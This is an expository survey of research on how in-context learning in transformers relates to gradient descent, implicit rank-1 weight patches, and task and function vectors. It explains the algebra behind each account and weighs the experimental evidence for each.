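Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the stronger claim that ordinary language models do implicit fine-tuning. Their argument starts from the way gradient descent changes a linear layer. The change is a sum of outer products, each of which multiplies a column vector by a row vector to make a matrix:

ΔW = Σᵢ eᵢx′ᵢᵀ

where x′ᵢ is a training input and eᵢ is the error signal for its output, scaled by the step size. Applied to a new input x, this gives Σᵢ eᵢ(x′ᵢ·x), which is linear attention with the errors as values and the training inputs as keys.

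Dai and colleagues ran the same algebra backwards. If the demonstration tokens have keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, linear attention to them gives

Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q = ΔW_ICL q

Attention to the query's own text can likewise be written as a matrix W₀ times q, so the head's total output is (W₀ + ΔW_ICL)q. The demonstrations then look like an update to W₀, and Dai and colleagues call the values vᵢ "meta-gradients".

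The algebra is correct for linear attention, but it holds for any keys and values, including those of a network with random weights. In the regression construction, each value is a prediction error, so the sum is the gradient of a loss. Dai and colleagues did not show that the values in a language model are errors. If they were, a demonstration whose label the model already predicted perfectly would contribute nothing. Real attention also has a softmax, which linear attention omits. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) derives an exact version for transformers, but its step sizes depend on the query, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the update is finished before the query arrives.

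The claims also differ in what gradient descent is supposed to change. In the regression studies, it is a small linear model held in the activations, whereas Dai and colleagues compare prompting with gradient descent on the transformer's own weights. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) stresses that evidence for one claim does not carry over to the other.

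### The comparison on real tasks

Dai and colleagues tested their claim on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text-classification datasets. The prompted model saw up to 32 demonstrations. For the fine-tuned model, they used the same examples in the same order, took one gradient step on each, and changed only the key and value matrices. They used four measures:

- **Recall of corrections.** Among the queries that the original model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right, this is the share that the prompted model also got right.
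- **Change in attention output.** This is the cosine similarity between the change that the prompt causes at the last token and the change that fine-tuning causes, averaged over layers.
- **Attention within the query.** This is the cosine similarity between the two models' attention scores for the query's own tokens, before the softmax.
- **Attention to training tokens.** This is the Kendall correlation between two rankings of the demonstration tokens, or the share of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the prompted model, the ranking uses its attention weights. The fine-tuned model no longer sees these tokens, so its ranking uses dot products between the last token's query vector and the query vectors recorded for the training tokens.

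| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of corrections | 85.6% | 89.4% | none given |
| Change in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Attention within the query | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Attention to training tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

All four results suggest some similarity, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The recall is high partly because the prompted models were accurate overall. Averaged over the six datasets, the smaller model scored 76% with demonstrations, 64% after fine-tuning and 55% with neither, so with demonstrations it would have got many of the same queries right whatever its method. Fine-tuning also improved accuracy less than half as much as demonstrations did. A cosine similarity of 0.2 between the internal changes means that most of each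 change is in a direction the other does not share.

Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to design a new kind of attention. Optimizers often add momentum, a running average of past gradients, so they added a running average of past values to each attention output. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy with demonstrations from 51.9% to 54.7% over six datasets. But the change also makes the model favour recent tokens, a bias already known to help language models, so the gain is weak evidence for the analogy.

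### Order, sparsity and purpose-built training

Shen and colleagues first objected that the regression experiments used models trained specifically for in-context learning. Every training sequence was a list of inputs and targets from the same family of problems as the test. Language models learn from ordinary text, which rarely has this structure, so they may not learn the same algorithm.

They also compared the constructed weights with real ones. At the width of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of those in the value matrix. The real matrices had far fewer entries near zero. This objection is weaker than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues had noted, only certain products of the matrices need to match, so many dense key and query matrices would compute the same thing.

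The constructed output matrix also contains the factor η/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, and Shen and colleagues asked how fixed weights could adapt when N changes. This may not be a serious problem for ordinary attention, because the softmax already divides by a total that grows with the number of tokens.

Their main argument is that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of the demonstrations. If in-context learning were equivalent to some training algorithm, reordering the demonstrations would change the outputs of both by the same amount. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the demonstrations before each step, so their order makes no difference. But a language model processes them from left to right, and its answers often depend on which one comes last.

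Shen and colleagues measured order sensitivity in LLaMA-7B on AGNews, a set of news articles to sort by topic. They put 8 demonstrations in 10 different orders and added up how much the output probability of each token in the vocabulary varied between orders. The prompted model was much more sensitive to order than models fine-tuned on the same examples. This was also true when they fine-tuned with small batches or with Adam, a common optimizer, and in two other language models.

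The result rules out an exact equivalence with full-batch gradient descent. It is less clear whether it also rules out an equivalence with online gradient descent, which takes a step after each example. Suppose two demonstrations give conflicting targets, 3 and 5, for the input 1. Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.5, full-batch descent moves to 2 in either order. Online descent ends at 3.25 if the 5 comes last and at 2.75 if the 3 comes last.

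Deutch and colleagues make this reply on behalf of Dai and colleagues, who had trained on one example at a time. Shen and colleagues tested small batches, but they trained for up to 200 passes and measured sensitivity to order every 20 passes. Repeated passes reduce the influence of order, and Shen and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as training continued. Their experiment therefore did not test the single pass that Dai and colleagues had used.

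Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most likely next tokens. A prompted model and a fine-tuned model shared fewer of these tokens than two prompted models given the same demonstrations in different orders. The difference remained when they fine-tuned only the value matrix of one layer, where a hidden regression model might plausibly be. But fine-tuned models with different step sizes and training lengths also shared few tokens with each other, so low overlap does not show that prompting uses a different algorithm. Eight examples may have been too few for stable fine-tuning. Accuracy on AGNews was 42% after training on 8 examples and 69% after training on 512.

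### Similar scores from untrained models

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison by Dai and colleagues with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the measure of attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had subtracted the baseline, but only after scaling every vector to length one. The baseline then no longer cancels completely. Suppose the baseline is z, and the prompt and the fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors r and r′, each √3 times as long as z and perpendicular to everything else. Both sums are twice as long as z, so after scaling and subtracting, the two changes point along r − z and r′ − z. Their cosine similarity is

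‖z‖² / (2‖z‖ · 2‖z‖) = 1/4

Two unrelated changes can thus score higher than the averages of 0.186 and 0.225 that Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues subtracted the baseline without scaling first, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They then applied the corrected measure to a model with random weights, which cannot learn from demonstrations. Its average similarity over five datasets was 0.088, compared with 0.086 for the trained model, so similarity at this level does not come from a learned form of gradient descent. The results for attention scores were more mixed. After a similar correction, similarity averaged 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the untrained one, and the trained model scored clearly higher on three of the five datasets. Training may therefore produce some similarity in where the models attend, but this measure does not show that gradient descent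 is the reason.

Another objection is that information moves through the layers differently in in-context learning and fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, the change at layer 10 can depend only on the layers below it, because the forward pass has not yet reached the layers above. In fine-tuning, the gradient for layer 10 comes back from the output through all the layers above it.

Deutch and colleagues designed a form of gradient descent without this problem. It uses the model's unembedding to turn each layer's output into a prediction of the next token, then updates that layer to improve its own prediction, so no error signal travels between layers. Averaged over six datasets, similarity to prompting rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. These similarities remained low, and the new method produced larger gradients, which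 may account for part of the improvement.

### The claim in 2025 and 2026

Defenders of the gradient-descent account have mostly made it more specific. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a model that processes its input only from left to right performs a kind of online gradient descent whose steps do not shrink, so it may never converge to the best solution. This fits the sensitivity to order better than the full-batch version. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the idea from linear attention to softmax attention and from regression to classification. It proposes kernel gradient descent, in which a measure of similarity between inputs replaces the dot product.

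Researchers also still repeat the broader claim by Dai and colleagues. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), which studies how to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, describes in-context learning as a form of implicit fine-tuning. Chlon and Huang, by contrast, say that the gradient-descent account describes stylised models.

Their description fits the evidence better. Transformers can perform gradient descent on regression problems, and small ones learn to do so when trained on such problems. Nobody has shown that a pretrained language model does the same with ordinary demonstrations, or that it imitates fine-tuning of its own weights. The 2025 *IA2* experiments are some further evidence against the second, stronger claim, because the attention outputs of prompted and fine-tuned models had low similarity in the middle layers.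 Some layers of a language model may still fit a small implicit model by something like gradient descent, since the existing tests looked for a match with changes to the transformer's own weights.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) expresses a prompt's effect exactly as rank-1 weight updates, without assuming any such algorithm. These updates can be written as gradient steps on a specially constructed loss, but they have to be recomputed for every token.

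## Rewriting a prompt as a weight update

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that any effect a prompt has on a token inside a transformer block could also be produced by changing the block's weights, and it gives a formula for the change. This change is called an implicit weight patch. With the patch, the model gives the same output without the prompt as it originally gave with the prompt. The model never computes the patch itself, and processes the prompt in the ordinary way. This is a weaker claim than the gradient-descent account, which attributes a particular algorithm to a model that reads demonstrations.

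### The smallest patch

Consider one token, such as "Egypt" at the end of the capitals prompt, and a simplified block in which attention feeds straight into the MLP. Let a be the attention output for that token without the demonstrations, and a + d the output with them. The vector d contains everything that the demonstrations change at this token in this block. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W, so with the demonstrations it computes

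W(a + d) = Wa + Wd

Without them it would compute only Wa. A patch M has to make up the difference:

(W + M)a = Wa + Wd, which requires Ma = Wd

The solution that Dherin and colleagues give is

M = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying this by a gives Wd, because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and cancels the denominator. The rest of the MLP then receives the same input as it would with the prompt, so the block's output is the same. This works whenever a is not zero. M is the outer product of two vectors, so it has rank 1, the lowest rank a LoRA update can have.

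Suppose W has 2 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the unprompted input is a = (1, 0), and the prompt adds d = (0, 1). With the prompt, the MLP computes W(1, 1) = (2, 3). Since Wd = (0, 3) and ‖a‖² = 1, the patch M has a 3 at the lower left and zeros elsewhere. The patched matrix W + M has rows (2, 0) and (3, 3), and multiplying it by a also gives (2, 3).

Other matrices would work as well. A patch with rows (0, 0) and (3, 5) gives the same result, because the second entry of a is zero and cancels the 5. Every solution has the form M + N, where N is a matrix with Na = 0. The rows of M are all multiples of a and the rows of N are all perpendicular to a, so their sizes add as in Pythagoras's theorem:

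‖M + N‖² = ‖M‖² + ‖N‖²

Size here means the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The total is smallest when N is zero, so the smallest patch is M. M also has no effect on any input perpendicular to a.

Strictly, M is the smallest patch that gives the rest of the MLP the same input as the prompt did. The later steps are nonlinear and can turn different inputs into the same output, so a smaller matrix might sometimes produce the right output too.

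### A different patch for every token

The patch from the example fails on other tokens. For a second token with a = (1, 1) and d = (1, 0), the MLP computes W(2, 1) = (4, 3) with the prompt, but the patched matrix gives (2, 6). The right patch for this token has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and matches the first patch in only one entry, a zero.

The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (3, −3) gives both tokens the corrections they require, (0, 3) for the first and (2, 0) for the second. These two requirements determine the matrix completely, so a third token with a = (2, 1), the sum of the first two inputs, will get the correction (2, 3), the sum of the first two corrections. That is right only if d for the third token happens to be (1, 1).

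A single patch can therefore be exact for every token only if the correction Wd is a linear function of a. There is no reason to expect this with softmax attention, because each token's attention weights on the demonstrations depend on its query vector through an exponential, and the mixture of values it receives from them changes with those weights. Dherin and colleagues also conclude that one fixed update cannot represent a context exactly in a general transformer.

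Fine-tuning has to serve every token with one weight change, whereas an implicit weight patch is exact because it can be different each time.

### From one block to a language model

In a real transformer, a skip connection also carries the hidden state around the MLP and adds it to the MLP's output. Restoring the MLP's input is then not enough, because the hidden state carried by the skip connection still lacks d. Dherin and colleagues correct this by adding d to the MLP's output bias. This is the same operation as steering, except that d is recomputed for each token.

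In a model with many blocks, the method patches one block at a time, from the bottom up. Once the first block's patched output matches its prompted output, the second block has the right input for this token and can be patched the same way, and so on to the top. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the patched and prompted calculations differed by only about 10⁻⁶.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, derived patches for every position in the text, every block, and blocks with standard layer normalization, which rescales vectors before attention and again before the MLP. If f is the MLP's full input without the prompt and g its input with the prompt, the patch becomes

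M = W(g − f)fᵀ / ‖f‖²

They checked the formula on a five-layer transformer trained on regression and then compared the directions of the patches. Positions that had similar patches in one block generally had similar patches in the others. But the last token's patches had no consistent relationship from block to block. In this small model at least, reading a prompt did not correspond to changing the weights in the same direction at every layer.

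Current language models also differ from the simple block in ways that break the original proof. Google's open Gemma models have no bias terms, so there is nowhere to add d. Their MLPs are gated: one matrix, W_gate, produces numbers that control how much of a second matrix's output, from W_up, passes through. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues derived exact patches for this design. W_gate and W_up each get a rank-1 patch of the usual form. To restore d on the path around the MLP, they use a vector m that multiplies the MLP's normalized output entry by entry:

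change in m = d ÷ (normalized MLP output), entry by entry

This update is exact but can require very large changes to m. If the prompt shifts one entry of the hidden state by 0.5 and the MLP's normalized output there is 0.001, the corresponding entry of m must change by 500. The update fails if the output is zero. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore derived a more stable version, which puts most of the correction into the MLP's last matrix and leaves a small remainder for m.

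They tested the patches on Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, using prompts such as a request for a Martian weather forecast by an irritable robot. For each new token, the procedure was:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and everything generated so far, and record the output of every block.
2. Run the model on the latest token alone. At each block, starting from the bottom, compute the patch that makes its output match the recorded one.
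3. Compare the next-token probabilities of the patched and original models, then discard the patches and repeat for the next token.

If the two models predicted different tokens, both continued with the original model's token. With 32-bit numbers, their predictions matched on every token. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, they matched on 87.5% of tokens, and the more stable patches raised this to 100%. The method also worked when the prompt contained an image. On Falcon-7B, a model with a different block design, the predictions matched on every token in both formats.

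The agreement confirms that the algebra is right and that computers can carry it out accurately enough. It can show little else about in-context learning, because step 1 already runs the model with the prompt and the patches are built to reproduce the result.

The same framework covers most current architectures, including mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. Goldwaser and colleagues identify one exception, a block that normalizes the MLP's output and has no adjustable scale afterwards. This limits the length of the MLP's contribution, so attention can shift the hidden state by more than any change to the MLP could compensate for. They say no real architecture has this design.

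They also note that infinitely many patches reproduce the same output. In principle, a patch to the last block alone could absorb the whole prompt, but this was numerically unreliable in practice. Spreading the correction over the last few blocks worked almost as well as patching every block. Because researchers partly choose where to patch, a patch's location does not reveal where in the model the demonstrations had their effect.

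### What the identity shows

The theorem is a vector version of simple arithmetic. If a layer has a single weight of 3 and its input rises from 1 to 2, its output rises from 3 to 6. Doubling the weight to 6 and keeping the input at 1 gives the same output. Any change to a layer's input, whatever its cause, can be rewritten as a change to the layer.

The identity therefore holds for any prompt and any weights. A capitals prompt with shuffled answers has an exact patch, and so does a string of random letters or any prompt given to a network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues point out this generality, and their proof does not require attention, since it also applies to a recurrent network. An implicit weight patch exists whether or not the model is learning, so its existence is not evidence that in-context learning is a form of fine-tuning.

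The rewriting also works in reverse. If fine-tuning adds ΔW to a matrix, it adds the vector ΔWx to the matrix's output for an input x, and one could add that vector directly without changing the weights. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) uses this to turn weight updates into what it calls steering prompts. Here too, the exact translation depends on the input.

Dherin and colleagues also describe the patches as a kind of gradient descent. Suppose the prompt's tokens arrive one at a time, and the patch is recalculated after each. This gives a sequence of matrices W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, and each step between them equals a gradient step on a loss of the form

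Lᵢ(W) = trace(Δᵢᵀ W)

where Δᵢ is computed from the change that the next token makes to the attention output. But any sequence of matrices can be written this way, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge. The loss is linear in W, so it has the same slope everywhere and no minimum. Taking steps down it does not amount to fitting the demonstrations.

The formula does give a measure of each token's contribution, which is zero if the token leaves the attention output unchanged. For linear attention with suitable hand-picked weights, the patches reproduce one actual gradient step on squared error, as in the regression construction by von Oswald and colleagues. That result comes from the choice of weights, not from the theorem.

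### Comparing the patches with real gradient updates

Dherin and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test whether a trained model's patches resemble the updates from actual fine-tuning. They trained a one-layer transformer to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. Each input was a pair of numbers, and its target was a weighted sum of the two, with new weights for every problem.

They then compared two ways of using the same examples. In one, they put the first i examples in the transformer's prompt and calculated the implicit weight patch for a new query. In the other, they fine-tuned the MLP matrix of the same trained transformer by gradient descent, one example at a time, with a tuned step size. The error on new queries fell similarly under both methods. The two weight changes also remained closely aligned, as measured by the cosine similarity between the matrices flattened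 into vectors.

Unlike the identity, this result could have come out differently, so it is some evidence of a resemblance. But other work had already found that transformers learn something like gradient descent in this setting. The model had one layer and was trained only on problems of this type. With two input numbers, the weights may also have few useful directions to move in, so two quite different learning methods would move them similarly.

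A control with an untrained transformer would make the alignment easier to interpret. When Deutch and colleagues added one to a related comparison in a language model, the untrained model's attention outputs scored as high as the trained model's. The result also may not carry over to language models, an objection Shen and colleagues made to earlier regression studies.

Dherin and colleagues also measured how much the patch changed with each additional example. With attention, the changes shrank towards zero as the prompt grew. When they replaced attention with a recurrent network, the changes stayed large and erratic. They suggest that this explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But the changes may shrink for a simpler reason. Attention computes a weighted average, and if the weights are roughly even, the hundredth token can move that average by only about a hundredth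 of the distance between the token's value and the average. The changes would then shrink even in a model that learned nothing from the examples.

### When one fixed patch is exact

A single patch that worked for every query would be much closer to what fine-tuning produces. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, showed that one exists if attention has no softmax. As in the algebra of Dai and colleagues, linear attention to the demonstrations multiplies the query q by a matrix, Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ, made from their keys and values. Because this matrix depends only on the demonstrations, a developer can compute it once, store it in the attention layer and delete the demonstrations. If there is one demonstration token with k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 2), the stored matrix has a 2 at the lower left and zeros elsewhere.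 It maps the query (3, 1) to (0, 6), the same output the demonstration would produce, and it matches the demonstration for every other query too.

This requires a new parameter, because changing the layer's existing weights is not enough. Linear attention computes its own version of this matrix from the input tokens. If those tokens are all zero vectors, the matrix is zero whatever the weights are, but the demonstrations would still have contributed something. Chen and colleagues therefore add a bias to the matrix. The method also requires a model that processes tokens from left to right, so that the query cannot change how the model processes the demonstrations.

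They tested it on sequences of letters in which each trigger letter is always followed by the same partner letter. The partners are chosen at random for each sequence, so the model can predict them only from earlier text. A 12-layer linear-attention transformer scored 99.95% with that text in the prompt and 2.23% without it, about the rate expected from guessing among 52 upper- and lower-case letters. After conversion, it scored 99.95% with no prompt.

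The conversion is perhaps better described as storage than learning. Chen and colleagues point out that a linear-attention model is equivalent to a recurrent network, which updates an internal state as it reads text. Adding their bias amounts to starting the network in the state it would have reached after reading the demonstrations.

Their result is also consistent with the token dependence of MLP patches. In linear attention, the fixed matrix acts on the query q, which the MLP does not receive directly, so an exact patch to the MLP still has to change from token to token even in this simple case.

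With softmax, the contribution of the demonstrations no longer reduces to one matrix, so Chen and colleagues approximated the softmax and applied the method to OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. The scores of the unprompted model differed from those of the prompted one by 16.56%. Conversion reduced this to 9.17%, which is still more than half of the original difference. The converted model did retain some of the context. When a sentence about where Bill Gates was born had been converted into its weights, it completed "He is the CEO of" with Microsoft. Without the conversion or the prompt, it named a cryptocurrency exchange.

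### Approximate fixed patches in ordinary transformers

For softmax attention, Dherin and colleagues proposed choosing the matrix that comes closest to the exact patches over a set of sample queries. If query i has attention output aᵢ and needs the correction Wdᵢ, this means minimizing

Σᵢ ‖Maᵢ − Wdᵢ‖²

This is ordinary least squares. In a one-layer transformer trained on regression, they fitted the matrix to between 1 and 100 queries and tested it on 100 others. A matrix fitted to only a few queries worked well on those queries but poorly on the test queries. The gap narrowed as more queries were used for fitting, and with enough of them the patched model came close to the prompted one.

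Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, applied the same idea to the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They ran the model on a few examples with and without an instruction, and at each layer calculated a fixed matrix by least squares and a fixed vector by averaging. Gemma has no biases, so they built the vector into the MLP's last matrix. The mean of the individual changes dᵢ is the best single vector in the least-squares sense, which gives a justification for the common practice of making steering vectors by averaging differences in activations.

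The fixed patches worked very well on some tasks and poorly on others:

| Task | With the prompt | With the patch and no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate Spanish words to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital, or the reverse | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up one of 8 invented dictionary entries | 100% | 99% |
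| Look up one of 32 invented dictionary entries | 100% | 91% |

Both results are slightly weaker than they look, because the arithmetic figure is the best score over ten update steps, on 20 test problems, and the translation scores measure similarity of meaning. When rewriting offensive comments politely, the patched model was about as inoffensive as the prompted model (6.2% toxic compared with 6.7%) but kept less of the original meaning.

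In the dictionary experiments, Mazzawi and colleagues calculated a single patch from a few phrasings of the lookup question. When they tested it with other phrasings, accuracy fell from 100% to 83.3% with 4 entries and from 91% to 42.7% with 32. They attribute this to overfitting, which is consistent with the mathematics. The least-squares solution is unique only if the sampled attention outputs span the whole space, and a few short examples probably contain far fewer tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. If so, the examples don't determine the patch's effect in many directions, and a new phrasing may depend on those directions.

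An independent test was much less favourable. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, translating it into French or adding 7 to a number. With 16 demonstrations, the model averaged 89.3% accuracy, while a fixed rank-1 patch based on Dherin and colleagues' formula averaged only 12.8%. The patch reached 58.8% on capitals but got nothing right in translation or arithmetic. Skianis and Likas tuned only the patch's layer and strength, so a more careful version could do better.

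They also trained a rank-1 patch to one MLP matrix by gradient descent on the same 16 examples, and it averaged 88.2%. A fixed rank-1 change can therefore be enough for these tasks. The other patch must have failed because of how its entries were chosen, since the trained patch was no more complex. The trained patch was fitted directly to the right answers, whereas the formula reproduces what the prompt did at particular tokens, which may not carry over.

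Fixed patches written by other AI models were also sensitive to wording. Skianis and Likas gave several leading models the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and the 16 examples, and let them edit the weights without computing gradients. In the runs it finished, Claude Fable 5.1 reached 88.5%, partly by adding examples from its own knowledge. When the test questions used a different layout, its edits scored 13% and the trained rank-1 patch scored 48%, while the original model prompted with the demonstrations still scored 89%. A prompted model recomputes the effect of the demonstrations for each new question, which a fixed patch cannot do.

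Broader examples reduce this problem. When Skianis and Likas told the editing models that the test would use four layouts and showed them all four, average accuracy rose from 32% to 78%, compared with 88% for demonstrations. In *Cortex*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) had the model write varied questions that a piece of context would help answer, then trained fixed changes to its MLP layers so that it imitated the answers it gave with that context. After 50 successive factual edits to a 14-billion-parameter model, these changes retained 88.9% of the improvement from the context.

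## Task and function vectors created by prompts

A single vector can carry much of the task information in a set of demonstrations. A task vector is a hidden state copied whole from a prompt with demonstrations, and a function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads. Both consist of activations that the model computes while processing a prompt, but the model never computes an implicit weight patch. These vectors are therefore more plausible candidates than the patch for something that prompting and fine-tuning might share.

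### Copying one hidden state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning has two stages. The early layers compress the demonstrations S into a vector θ, and the later layers use θ to answer the query x:

answer = f(x; θ(S))

A transformer need not work this way, because attention gives every layer access to both the demonstrations and the query. Hendel and colleagues separated the two stages as follows:

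1. Write a prompt with an arrow between each input and output, and end it with a dummy query, as in "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Run the model and record the hidden state of the last arrow at some layer L. This is the task vector θ.
3. Give the model only the real query, "Corn →", and replace the hidden state of its arrow at layer L with θ.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual. The answer should be "Yellow".

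The dummy query keeps information about corn out of θ. In step 3, the prompt contains no demonstrations, so θ is the model's only source of information about the task. Hendel and colleagues chose L by trying every layer on separate development data, and the best was an intermediate layer.

The experiments covered 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, such as translating a word, making it plural or naming a capital. With the task vector in place of demonstrations, seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. With neither, accuracy was 10–20%.

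Different demonstrations of the same task also produced similar vectors. When Hendel and colleagues passed the vectors through the unembedding, some of the highest-scoring tokens described the task. The top ten tokens for the vector for translation from French included "English", which was not in the prompt. Most of the other nine, such as "Mason" and "immer", had no obvious connection to translation.

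### Giving a prompt the wrong vector

These accuracies show that a task vector is enough to make a model do the task. When the model also has demonstrations, it might not rely on the vector, because its later layers could attend to the demonstrations again. Hendel and colleagues tested whether the model relies on the vector by giving it demonstrations of one task and inserting the vector of another.

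| Demonstrated task | Task of the inserted vector | Demonstrated task, no insertion | Inserted task, after insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter of the alphabet | Change to upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly did the inserted vector's task, which is good evidence that the vector causes the behaviour. The insertion also erased any information about the demonstrated task held at the last token in that layer. The model could then do the demonstrated task only if later layers recovered this information from the demonstrations, which rarely happened.

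An inserted vector does not always override a prompt that asks for a different task. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, studied models that take both images and text. They made a vector from a written instruction and inserted it into a prompt that already asked for something else. When both tasks were questions about an image's content, the model attempted the inserted task 36% of the time. It did so only 9% of the time when the same instruction was instead written in the system prompt, the text a developer places ahead of a conversation.

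### Summing the outputs of attention heads

A whole hidden state contains much besides the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the model that bring the task to the last token. They examined only attention heads, because attention is the only route between tokens. For capitals, their method works like this:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct demonstrations. For each head, average its output at the last token.
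2. Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that Japan might come with Santiago, and run the model again.
3. Repeat the shuffled run with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1. The head's score is the rise in the probability of the right answer. If "Cairo" goes from 10% to 16%, the score is 0.06.
4. Average each head's score over many prompts and tasks, and keep the set A of heads with the highest scores.
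5. Add up the average outputs of those heads for the task in question:

v = Σ ā_h, summed over the heads h in A

This is causal patching applied to one head at a time. Only a few heads are needed. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They used the same heads for every task, so only the heads' outputs differ between tasks. The selected heads mainly attend to the answers in the demonstrations.

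Todd and colleagues tested a function vector by adding it to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the model's layers. The table gives average accuracies over six tasks, counting only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten proper demonstrations.

| Model | Query alone | Query alone, with vector | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled demonstrations, with vector |
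|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vector worked better with shuffled demonstrations than with none. Even wrong pairs show the model the format and the kind of answer to expect, which the vector apparently supplies less reliably. The choice of heads also mattered. When Todd and colleagues averaged the last token's whole hidden state and added that instead, GPT-J's accuracy on the query alone was only 9.5%.

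Function vectors also work in text that looks nothing like a list of examples. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning 'The word "x" means', it produced the opposite of x within five tokens 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and 55.2% of the time with it. But adding a vector in the late layers had little effect. If the vector only raised the scores of likely answers, it should work there too, so it more likely triggers a calculation in the layers that follow.

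The function vector of a prompt is close to a weighted sum of contributions from its individual demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, calculated a vector for each prompt separately in Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They then blocked the last token's attention to all but one demonstration, which gave a vector vᵢ for each, and fitted

v ≈ Σ wᵢvᵢ

The weight wᵢ depends on the demonstration's position but is the same for every prompt. The fitted sums had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 to the real vectors, and reproduced most of the real vectors' effect when added to a query without demonstrations. This is partly because an attention head's output is already a weighted average of value vectors.

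The heads also respond to the content of the demonstrations. Some demonstrations fit more than one task. For example, if the task is to change certain letters in a word, a word without those letters stays the same and looks like an example of copying. Wang and colleagues put two such ambiguous demonstrations in the prompt for every clear one. The heads attended more to the clear ones, so the model does more than average its examples. This difference grew when the demonstrations could attend to earlier ones.

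### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector acts like one demonstration, blended from all the originals. Their theory concerns linear attention and regression. As in the gradient-descent construction, a single demonstration with input x̄ and output ȳ gives the model an estimate of the task proportional to

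W = ȳx̄ᵀ

This matrix has rank 1, so all its outputs are multiples of ȳ. It therefore cannot swap two items x and y unless they are equal or opposite. If W turns x into y and y back into x, both are multiples of ȳ, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c must be 1 or −1.

Dong and colleagues took this as a prediction about language models and tested it on two-way tasks. In one of these, the model has to switch the case of a letter, so that a becomes A but B becomes b. They gave LLaMA 7B ten demonstrations, or a task vector made from ten:

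| Task | One way: prompt / vector | Other way: prompt / vector | Both ways mixed: prompt / vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| English to Italian | 84% / 78% | 82% / 74% | 70% / 47% |
| Singular to plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |

With letters, the vector usually produced the right letter but did not determine whether it was uppercase or lowercase. The two exceptions were copying a letter, where x and y are equal and the vector scored 98%, and giving opposites, where it scored 73% compared with 83% for the prompt. Dong and colleagues equate giving opposites with y = −x.

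The clear failure on letters may come from the query rather than the rank-1 limit. The model computes a task vector just after reading a particular query. If that query is a lower-case letter, the vector may already represent "change to upper case" rather than "switch the case". It would then fail on about half of the test letters, whatever its rank. This would also explain the exceptions, because copying and giving opposites are the same instruction in both directions.

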